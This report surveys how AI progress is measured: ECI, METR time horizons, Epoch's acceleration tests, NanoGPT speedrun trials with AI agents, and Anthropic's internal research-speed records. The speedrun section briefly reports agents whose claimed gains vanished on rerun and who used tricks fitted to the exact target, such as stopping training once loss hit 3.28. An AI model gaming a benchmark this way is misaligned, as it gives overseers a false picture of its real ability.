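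## Benchmark indices once models pass expert scores

As models reach top scores on one test after another, analysts increasingly judge AI progress by two broader measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. The ECI showed no break in trend in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's pretraining loss. The time horizon converts a model's success on tasks into the time a skilled person would need to do them.

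### Joining benchmarks into one scale

A test that separated the models of 2023 is trivial for those of 2026, and the older models would score close to zero on today's hard tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* connects old and new tests through the models that took both. It gives each model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, so that the formula

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

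comes as close as possible to the actual scores. A benchmark with a high slope separates models sharply, but only within a narrow range of ability.

Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 88%. On a harder one, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, B is 2 units above A and C is 2 units above B. C is therefore 4 units above A, although the two have no benchmark in common.

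Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The scale doesn't mark where an average person or an expert would score, so ECI can't directly show whether progress changes when models reach the level of top humans.

Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year after that. When it split the models by type instead of by date, it found gains of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest. The record has kept rising at about 15 points a year, from 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 162.5 in June 2026 (Claude Fable 5).

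### The time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's measure. METR pays specialists to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. Models then attempt the same tasks. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain, METR's original method fits a curve for each model:

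ln(odds of success) = *a* − *b* × log₂(task length)

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model is equally likely to succeed or fail. If *b* is 0.69, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. A model with an 8-hour horizon then has a 33% chance of completing a 16-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 2-hour task.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the model works on it. A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

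Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Recent growth has been faster. GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6's was about 12 hours in February 2026, which is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration to October 2024.

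The newest horizons are very uncertain, because few of METR's tasks are long enough that the best models fail them. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 4.7 months, that range covers about 17 months of progress. METR now warns that its task suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### One series of models on three scales

Suppose a company releases one model a year, and each has four times its predecessor's odds of answering a test question correctly. Each question takes a person a minute. A longer task is a series of these questions, and the model fails the task if it gets any of them wrong.

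| Year | Correct answers | Log-odds | Length of task completed half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 1.1 | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 92% | 2.5 | 9 minutes |
| 3 | 98.0% | 3.9 | 34 minutes |
| 4 | 99.5% | 5.3 | 2.2 hours |
| 5 | 99.87% | 6.6 | 9 hours |
| 6 | 99.97% | 8.0 | 36 hours |

The share of correct answers almost stops rising after year 3. The log-odds rise steadily, by about 1.4 a year. Task length grows faster each year, and the last model adds more hours than all the earlier ones together. All three columns describe the same models, so someone could argue that returns are diminishing, constant or increasing, depending on which column they use.

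Real models show the same conflict. Cotra puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours, and less than three months later Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Measured in hours, that increase was larger than all previous progress in AI, but on ECI it was 5 points, about a fifth of the gap between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

The spacing of models on ECI depends on the assumed shape of its curve. With a slope of 1, its formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to one from 88% to 95%. A differently shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. The index is therefore better at ranking models than at showing that one gap is twice as large as another, which is the kind of comparison needed to claim that "the slope doubled". Scores could also rise faster without any change in the pace of general progress if newer benchmarks concentrate on the mathematics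 and coding that developers train for.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the scale of the time horizon by estimating how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI. Difficulty hardly rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes growth beyond 30 minutes more impressive, because each doubling takes a larger gain in ability.

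### Exhausted tests

Errors in a test can create a plateau on any of these scales. Suppose the answer key in the example is wrong for 2% of the questions. No model can then score above 98%, and the yearly gain in log-odds shrinks from 1.4 to about 0.5 in year 4 and 0.05 in year 6. The log-odds line, which was straight, flattens even though the models are improving as fast as before.

Small tests also make progress hard to see. A model that answers 99.9% of questions correctly makes a tenth as many errors as one that answers 99% correctly, yet there is about a one-in-three chance that both would get a perfect score on a 100-question test. A perfect score shows that a model's ability is well above the difficulty of the test, but not how far above.

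Analysts can correct for a benchmark's ceiling only if they know the highest attainable score. In its work on acceleration, described below, Epoch rescaled one benchmark so that the score expected from guessing counted as zero and the highest attainable score as 100%. That maximum becomes harder to establish when the models know more than the people who wrote the answers.

### Tasks that people can't complete

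Measuring the time horizon also requires people who can do the task. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR used an expert's estimate of the time for 29% of its tasks because too few people succeeded or it couldn't get a valid time. Timing people gets expensive as tasks get longer, since four attempts at a 200-hour task take 800 hours of skilled work and some may fail.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for these problems. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is expected when all human times are wrong by the same factor, because every model's horizon then changes by that factor and the growth rate stays the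 same.

An error that grows with task length would distort the estimated growth rate. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical specialist. METR would then underestimate the newest models' horizons, and the true trend would be steeper than the estimate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

Beyond top-human level, the problem is worse than a biased estimate because some tasks have no clear human completion time. Mathematicians had been working on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 before Alpöge and Claude proved it. One could set its human time at decades, centuries or infinity, and a model's horizon would depend heavily on that choice. Researchers can still use such problems to compare models with one another, but not to measure them against human completion times.

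### Epoch's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, added another data point and repeated the process.

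Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, fit these three best. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump, followed by progress about two to three times as fast.

Two straight lines would mean the pace changed only once, which is weak evidence of a feedback loop. But several curves that bend steadily upward also predicted well, so Epoch couldn't determine which kind of growth was under way.

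WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each problem and can't use outside tools, unlike in the conditions developers had recently trained them for. The result might also be a false negative, since the record includes only about a year of models that predate reasoning models.

The three measures that accelerated mainly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

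### One speed-up per company, or help from AI

The previous section described nostalgebraist's suggestion that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, about a year apart, when each began large-scale reinforcement learning. The rival explanation is that AI assistance caused Anthropic's later speed-up. The main support for this explanation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's pace was about twice its earlier rate and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

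Epoch's published scores allow a rough check. The last column is calculated from the scores and release dates.

| Company | From | To | ECI scores | Points per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 126.2 to 128.8 | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, May 2024 | o3, April 2025 | 128.8 to 147.1 | 20 |
| OpenAI | o3, April 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 147.1 to 161.7 | 14 |
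| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 126.5 to 141.8 | 15 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 141.8 to 146.9 | 9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 146.9 to 162.5 | 22 |

The benchmark scores of OpenAI's models are consistent with a one-time gain. They rose sharply as reasoning models arrived and then more slowly, even though OpenAI's researchers were using better and better AI tools.

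Anthropic's record is less clear. Its scores rose faster in late 2025, but after an unusually slow period. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5, they rose by an average of 16 points a year, about the same as in the year before, so some of the late speed-up may have been a recovery. Many of these scores are uncertain by 2 or 3 points, so starting from a different model would give a different rate. METR also had unpublished evidence, including results from unreleased models.

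Individual models can greatly affect such trends. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's progress and found that a jump at its Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, matched the data quite well. dprkay attributes the faster growth partly to Anthropic's use of Mythos in its own work. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts that AI assistance has made researchers productive enough to cause a large acceleration, and suggests that a recent jump in results may have come from an increase in training compute that can't continue.

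The next few models should help to settle what caused Anthropic's gain. If it came from a new training method, Anthropic's pace should level off as OpenAI's did. If it came from AI assistance, both companies should speed up again as their models improve.

### Work that needs judgment

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, but AI research also requires deciding which questions to ask. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements on 20 November and concluded that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

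In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results show two problems with measuring judgment. A test that every model fails is no better for measuring progress than one that every model passes, because designs could improve a lot before the first useful one appeared. And if models judge arguments less well than people do, experts have to spend time on the grading for each result.

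Judgment may matter more than coding for takeoff speed. As long as people have to choose the experiments, a steep time-horizon curve overstates how close AI is to doing research alone. This overstatement may already be visible in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that task lengths inferred from benchmarks far exceed those in OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work.

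### Best and consistent performance

A model that can do a task may not do it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

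The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. For every family, they were almost certain to get at least one of 16 tries right, with four tries on each version. But their chance of getting all 16 right averaged only 86%. Across all 18 models, the gap between these two probabilities ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

The errors clustered in certain questions. If a model with 97% accuracy made independent mistakes, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time, but the actual figure is much higher. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text. More computing power during use may therefore do little for a model's weakest abilities, even while it raises the best scores.

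The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had answered wrongly. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, a lower rate than the best models achieved on the whole exam. No one answered the same question twice, so the study doesn't show how consistent people would be.

Consistency matters for automated research because errors in long projects can go unnoticed and spoil later work. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%, which would require many more tasks and be very sensitive to broken ones. On the curve from the earlier example, where each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have only about a 7-minute horizon at 99%. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend. If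 they doubled every 4.7 months, the 99% horizon would reach 12 hours about two and a half years after the 50% horizon did.

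## Experiments on algorithmic progress and automated research

A new model usually has better algorithms, better data and more compute than the one before it, so past trends can't show how much each contributed. Experimenters can change one of these and hold the others fixed. They can also give AI systems a research problem and a budget, and compare the results with what people achieved.

### Removing past improvements

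In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested which inventions had made pretraining more efficient. They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

Researchers took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and retrained the model to measure how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. One of these components was the optimiser, the rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM (the standard design before the transformer), gave a factor of 21.7. Making the changes together gave only 7.9, so the improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for inventions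 outside the experiment, such as better data and tokenizers, raised the total to about 76, which still left a 290-fold gap.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The gains from improvements to the transformer since 2017 did not grow with scale in this way. At about 10^22 operations, the trend level for notable models in 2023, the extrapolated gains are much closer to the original estimate.

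| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 times | 8.5 |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times | 1.9 |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 11.7 |

Two inventions account for 88% of the doublings, and both help more on larger computers. Better data, tokenizers and many small improvements could explain the remaining factor of 6.5.

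However, Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, so the result depends on the trends continuing for another five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The two inventions still account for most of the progress if the difference in slopes is 25% larger or smaller. The experiments don't cover data selection or reinforcement learning, though. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than inventions that depend on scale.

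### Progress with a fixed stock of chips

Training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year. At that pace, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% a year, even if nobody improves the transformer. Comparing the same models with an ordinary transformer instead would show no growth in their advantage.

AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would lose this source of growth, and the loss could be large. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency rose only about 20-fold from 2012 to 2023 for a developer limited to 10^16 operations throughout, or 4.3 doublings rather than 11.7. If the same research effort had produced only 4.3 doublings, *r* for language models would be about 0.7 instead of 1.89.

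That figure is probably too low for a leading AI company, because it already has plenty of chips. If a laboratory in 2012 had owned the computers of 2023, inventing the transformer would have raised its efficiency several hundredfold in one step. An automated laboratory could make similar leaps if more such inventions remain to be found at today's scale.

Gundlach and colleagues warn that a laboratory short of chips might discard some valuable inventions because they may look modest, or even harmful, in small models. But in their own experiment, the transformer's steeper scaling curve was visible in models with under 30 million parameters. AI researchers who tested each idea at several small sizes could perhaps spot many of the best ones with little compute.

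### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, is the nearest thing to a controlled experiment with a long history. Entrants must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. According to Jordan's *modded-nanogpt*, the competition's code repository, this target matches AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2. Because the chips, text and target never change, a faster time has to come from better methods or better code.

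| Period | Record time | Speed-up | Average time per halving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes to about 3 minutes | 15 times | 2 months |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | 3 minutes to 86 seconds | 2.1 times | 13 months |
| March to June 2026 | 86 to 77 seconds | 1.1 times | 20 months |
| June to late October 2026 | 77 to 40 seconds | 1.9 times | 5 months |
| 28 October 2026 | 39.9 to 6.7 seconds | 6 times | a single record |

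Until the summer of 2026, progress on the NanoGPT speedrun seemed to show clear diminishing returns. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes an earlier stall, when the record stayed near 3 minutes for the first half of 2025.

In April 2026, METR (2026) classified the first 77 speedrun records by the source and originality of their ideas. Techniques imported directly from elsewhere made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted techniques 3 times, and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records used an idea invented for the speedrun, compared with a third of the later ones. So the easy early gains came largely from applying research that had already been published. Relatively simple changes accounted for a factor of 21 of the total 31-fold speedup.

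The speedrun measures time, whereas Gundlach and colleagues counted operations, which helps explain why they found little benefit from small changes. Code that makes better use of a chip saves time without saving operations. The 700-fold gain since GPT-2 cited at the start of the report was also measured in training time on fixed hardware. In operations alone, two analyses cited by METR put progress at only 1.6 to 1.7 times a year.

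After the catching-up phase, gains per record stopped shrinking. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists 25 consecutive records that cut the record time from 181 to 132 seconds. Each cut it by 0.2% to 3.6%, with a median of 1.1%. In July, METR (2026) used interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's analysis of the code to estimate the human effort behind the records. It estimated that each 1% improvement cost about $200 in labour before January 2025 and about $2,500, or 16 hours, after that. The cost stayed at that higher level while the record time more than halved.

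Taken at face value, a constant cost means that β was close to zero, so improvements weren't getting harder to find and *r* was very high. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The same data can also suggest a low *r*. Cumulative labour grew fivefold in the later period, from about $50,000 to $250,000, while training became 2.3 times as fast. That is 1.2 doublings of speed for 2.3 doublings of research, or an *r* of about 0.5. This figure leaves out the earlier research that contributors drew on. With it included, total research would have grown less than fivefold and *r* would be higher. Because the history is so short, the estimate of *r* depends mostly on what one counts as research.

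Then Brunborg cut the time by 83% with a single new method, which lets the network look up hints based on short sequences of tokens. This was a bigger improvement than all the others since the start of 2025 combined. At the earlier rate, it would have taken nearly 180 separate gains of 1% and about 2,800 hours of work. Large gains were therefore still possible after a long run of small, regular ones.

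### AI agents at the frontier of the speedrun

Only four of the 77 records up to March 2026 are credited jointly to an AI agent and a person, and METR judged none of the four ideas to be deep. Recent human records were not very different, so four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people. One agent, Station, found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months. Nobody has published how much compute these agents used, how often they failed or how much people guided them.

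In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* gave agents the code for a speedrun record and, in some trials, a description of the next improvement. The agents struggled to reproduce improvements that people had already made, even with detailed hints.

METR's July trial set the harder task of beating the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Six models each had five days and up to $10,000 to cover the cost of both the model and its experiments. METR calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human expert would achieve the same gain. The agent is better value than the expert below that budget but worse value above it.

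GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR reran their programs. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, roughly what one or two human records achieve. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted the changes that produced about 60% of that gain. Some of the rest came from tricks fitted to the exact target, such as stopping training as soon as the loss reached 3.28.

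The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. For Opus 4.8, it falls to $120 if people can find a 1% improvement for $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000. The shape of the curves relating spending to improvement is more informative than the horizon. People spent roughly the same amount on each further 1%, while agents had diminishing returns, with each doubling of spending producing a broadly similar gain. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement and quickly exhausts them, so running it again yields little.

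Other agents also made modest improvements to speedrun records. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work on a separate track, where entrants compete to use the fewest training steps and may change little except the optimiser and its settings. Two agents used 14,000 chip-hours on about 10,000 training runs. The better one cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Wang (2026) reports that an automated system from the company Recursive cut the main record by 3% in June, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

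### Stronger models and better experiments

A much larger trial in August started agents further behind the best known result. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models, each with eight H200 chips and no internet access. The agents began with a well-tuned program that needed 3,290 training steps, while the best known program needed 2,600. To claim a record, an agent had to train its model eight times from fixed random starting points and beat the target on average by a margin that would occur by chance about once in a thousand attempts.

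| Model | Share of the gap closed after one day | Share closed by the end | Length of best run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Returns to extra time diminished for the best model, Fable 5, which needed another 7.7 days to gain as much as it had in the first day. But newer models got much further than the ones they replaced, so a developer that keeps improving its models isn't limited to the returns from any one model.

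The 82% overstates how well Fable 5 would do on an unsolved problem. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones, which the models could have learned about in training. Prime Intellect also continued only the most promising of several runs, which favours lucky ones. Two runs by the same model typically differed by 54 steps after a day, or 8% of the gap. In a smaller trial by the company Intology, which Prime Intellect cites, agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress in 2.7 days.

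The August trial supports one answer to the compute bottleneck, Davidson's argument that better researchers can get more from each experiment. Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared the models after equal numbers of experiments. Most models had similar ideas, but weaker ones dropped an idea after a single bad result or blamed it for failures caused by their own programming errors. Stronger ones repeated tests with borderline results and retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed. In 42 runs, agents also discovered that the chips add a little randomness to the results. This randomness is much smaller than the variation between random starting points, so an agent that tested two versions from the same starting point could detect smaller improvements without using more compute.

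Low-compute simulations replaced some experiments, but they were not reliable substitutes. Kimi K3 used one to improve a calculation inside the optimiser. The new version looked nearly ideal in the simulation but made the real model slightly worse.

Human entrants seem to have been less constrained by compute. The two contributors METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's agent runs, although METR thinks its set-up encouraged waste. If AI makes ideas plentiful, experiments could become the bottleneck even in a field where they weren't before.

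Agents can also improve the tools they work with. Prime Intellect gave some models a workspace where they could write their own programs for running and comparing experiments. Kimi K3 closed 52% of the gap with this workspace and 46% with its standard tools. The difference is 44 steps, less than the usual difference between two identical runs after a day, so it's very weak evidence that the workspace helped.

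These trials measure research ability, but they don't test the whole feedback loop. The agents improved a tiny language model, and nothing they found made the agents themselves better at research.

### From a small model to a large one

The speedrun's model has 124 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as a large modern model, but some techniques from the speedrun have worked at much larger scale. The optimiser Muon, introduced in the third record, helped train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many of the latest improvements to nanochat, a program that trains a model as good as the original GPT-2, came from the speedrun.

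Other improvements probably won't transfer. The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' changes in METR's trial as mostly "fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. Brunborg's lookup method may also help a tiny network more than a large one, because a tiny network can't memorise many phrases. Developers can find out whether these methods transfer only by testing them in bigger models.

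Another weakness of small public competitions as a test of AI is that models may have seen the answers. When METR started agents from an older record, it found signs that they had learned about later records in training. Starting from the newest record avoids this but leaves less for the agents to find, especially if other agents have already worked on it. Pretraining is also only one part of AI research, and progress on it is unusually easy to score.

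### Experiments that could measure returns

Compute and research staff grew together in the historical data, but an experiment could separate their effects by randomly assigning different amounts of compute to matched research teams. If teams with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many useful improvements, the compute bottleneck would be weak, and estimates of *r* would need little correction for it. If they found only a tenth as many, extra AI researchers would help little without more compute.

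Giving other teams the same compute but more labour would test how well labour can replace compute, but small differences in staffing wouldn't reveal much. Under the production function described earlier, with equal weights, ten times the labour raises research input 2.8-fold if ρ is −0.2 and 3.2-fold if ρ is 0. Few experiments could distinguish these results, although a ρ of −0.2 implies a cap on research speed and a ρ of 0 does not. With 100 times the labour, the increases are 6-fold and 10-fold. AI agents make such a large difference in labour affordable for the first time, but the result would also depend on how well the agents work in parallel.

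A similar design could measure whether ideas get harder to find. Experimenters would start the same agent from several points in the speedrun's history and give it the same budget each time. Equal percentage gains from every starting point would suggest that β is near zero, and smaller gains from later ones that it is higher. The experiment would need agents that had not been exposed to later records, which may require training a model specially.

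METR would like to see people with and without AI compared on the same optimisation problem. Its July trial tested only agents working alone, and people with AI might do much better than either agents alone or people without AI. If so, progress could already be speeding up even though autonomous agents gain only 1% or 2% at the frontier.

Epoch AI wants experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues at larger scales that also include better data and post-training. If the gains from algorithms kept growing with scale, a software-only acceleration would look less likely. If most of the gains came from data, the pace of progress would depend on how well AI can produce and select training data. Only a few companies have enough chips to run these tests near the frontier, and they would have to divert them from their own research or products.

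## Records from inside AI companies

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began to publish records of their researchers' work with AI models. These records come closer than any public trial to showing the feedback loop in operation. Public trials give agents a tiny model and a small budget, whereas company researchers use the newest models every day, sometimes before release, and with far more computing power.

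### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR made the most detailed outside study. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

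Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published assessment. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold details that could speed up other developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version would not have settled the matter either.

Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Outsiders can examine only part of the evidence, the trend in AECI, which is Anthropic's variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

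| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | about 1.7 times |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the public data alone can't rule out a very small acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thought the 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

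The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in pace, because the newer ones don't fit a single jump at the model called Mythos with the old pace before and after. The public models alone could be described that way, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that the Mythos jump came from a larger training run. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration as a whole, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

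METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, and that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI produced a 1.7-fold speed-up. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, AI contributed a factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 and everything else contributed a factor of 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15.

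The 80% figure is a judgment by people who saw the redacted evidence, because nobody can run a second Anthropic without AI assistance for comparison. METR also relied on judgment when it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. That analysis might have been the best evidence anywhere on whether researchers already have too few chips for their experiments.

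### Eight times as much code

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's shared codebase. Tom's Hardware lists two other results from the same publication. Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. In a recurring test of how much a model can speed up training code, the speed-up rose from about 3-fold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

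Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code merged per person had reached 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level by the last quarter of 2025, then rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. It adds that the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless argues that the eightfold increase in code implies a research uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone, meaning that the agents helped as much as making researchers more than twice as fast at everything. Suppose that before AI, researchers spent half their time coding and half on other work, such as thinking, planning and discussing results. In the simplest model, research output is the square root of the amount of code times the square root of the amount of other work. Eight times the code with the same other work then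 gives 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83 times the research output.

This result hardly depends on how well code replaces other work. If code replaces other work easily, researchers should spend more of their time coding, so a modest speed-up per hour is enough to produce eight times the code. If it replaces other work poorly, they should spend less of their time coding, and the eightfold rise requires an enormous speed-up per hour. The table shows the results of Kwa's formulas for three elasticities of substitution.

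| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding, formerly 50% | Research uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

If code could not substitute for other work at all, researchers could use at most twice as much code, because spending all their time on other work would only double that work. Kwa concludes that the eightfold rise in code rules out strong complementarity, provided that researchers divide their time sensibly.

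The result depends on how much of research was originally coding. Kwa uses one half, which is roughly the median answer from the people Kwa asked. If coding were a third of research, the uplift would be exactly 2, and if it were a quarter, the uplift would be 1.7.

A more serious objection is that an increase in code doesn't imply an equal increase in progress. AI tends to write more lines for the same function. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers with AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task as they did without it. Much of the new code may also be barely useful, because people now ask for tools and tests they would never have written by hand. Some of it improves products rather than research. Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues, thinks these effects together could be large enough to invalidate the argument.

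| Assumption about the new code | Increase in useful code | Research uplift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All as valuable as the old code | 8 times | 2.8 |
| 1.83 times as long for the same function | 4.4 times | 2.1 |
| 1.5 times as long, and half of the remainder worth almost nothing | 2.7 times | 1.6 |

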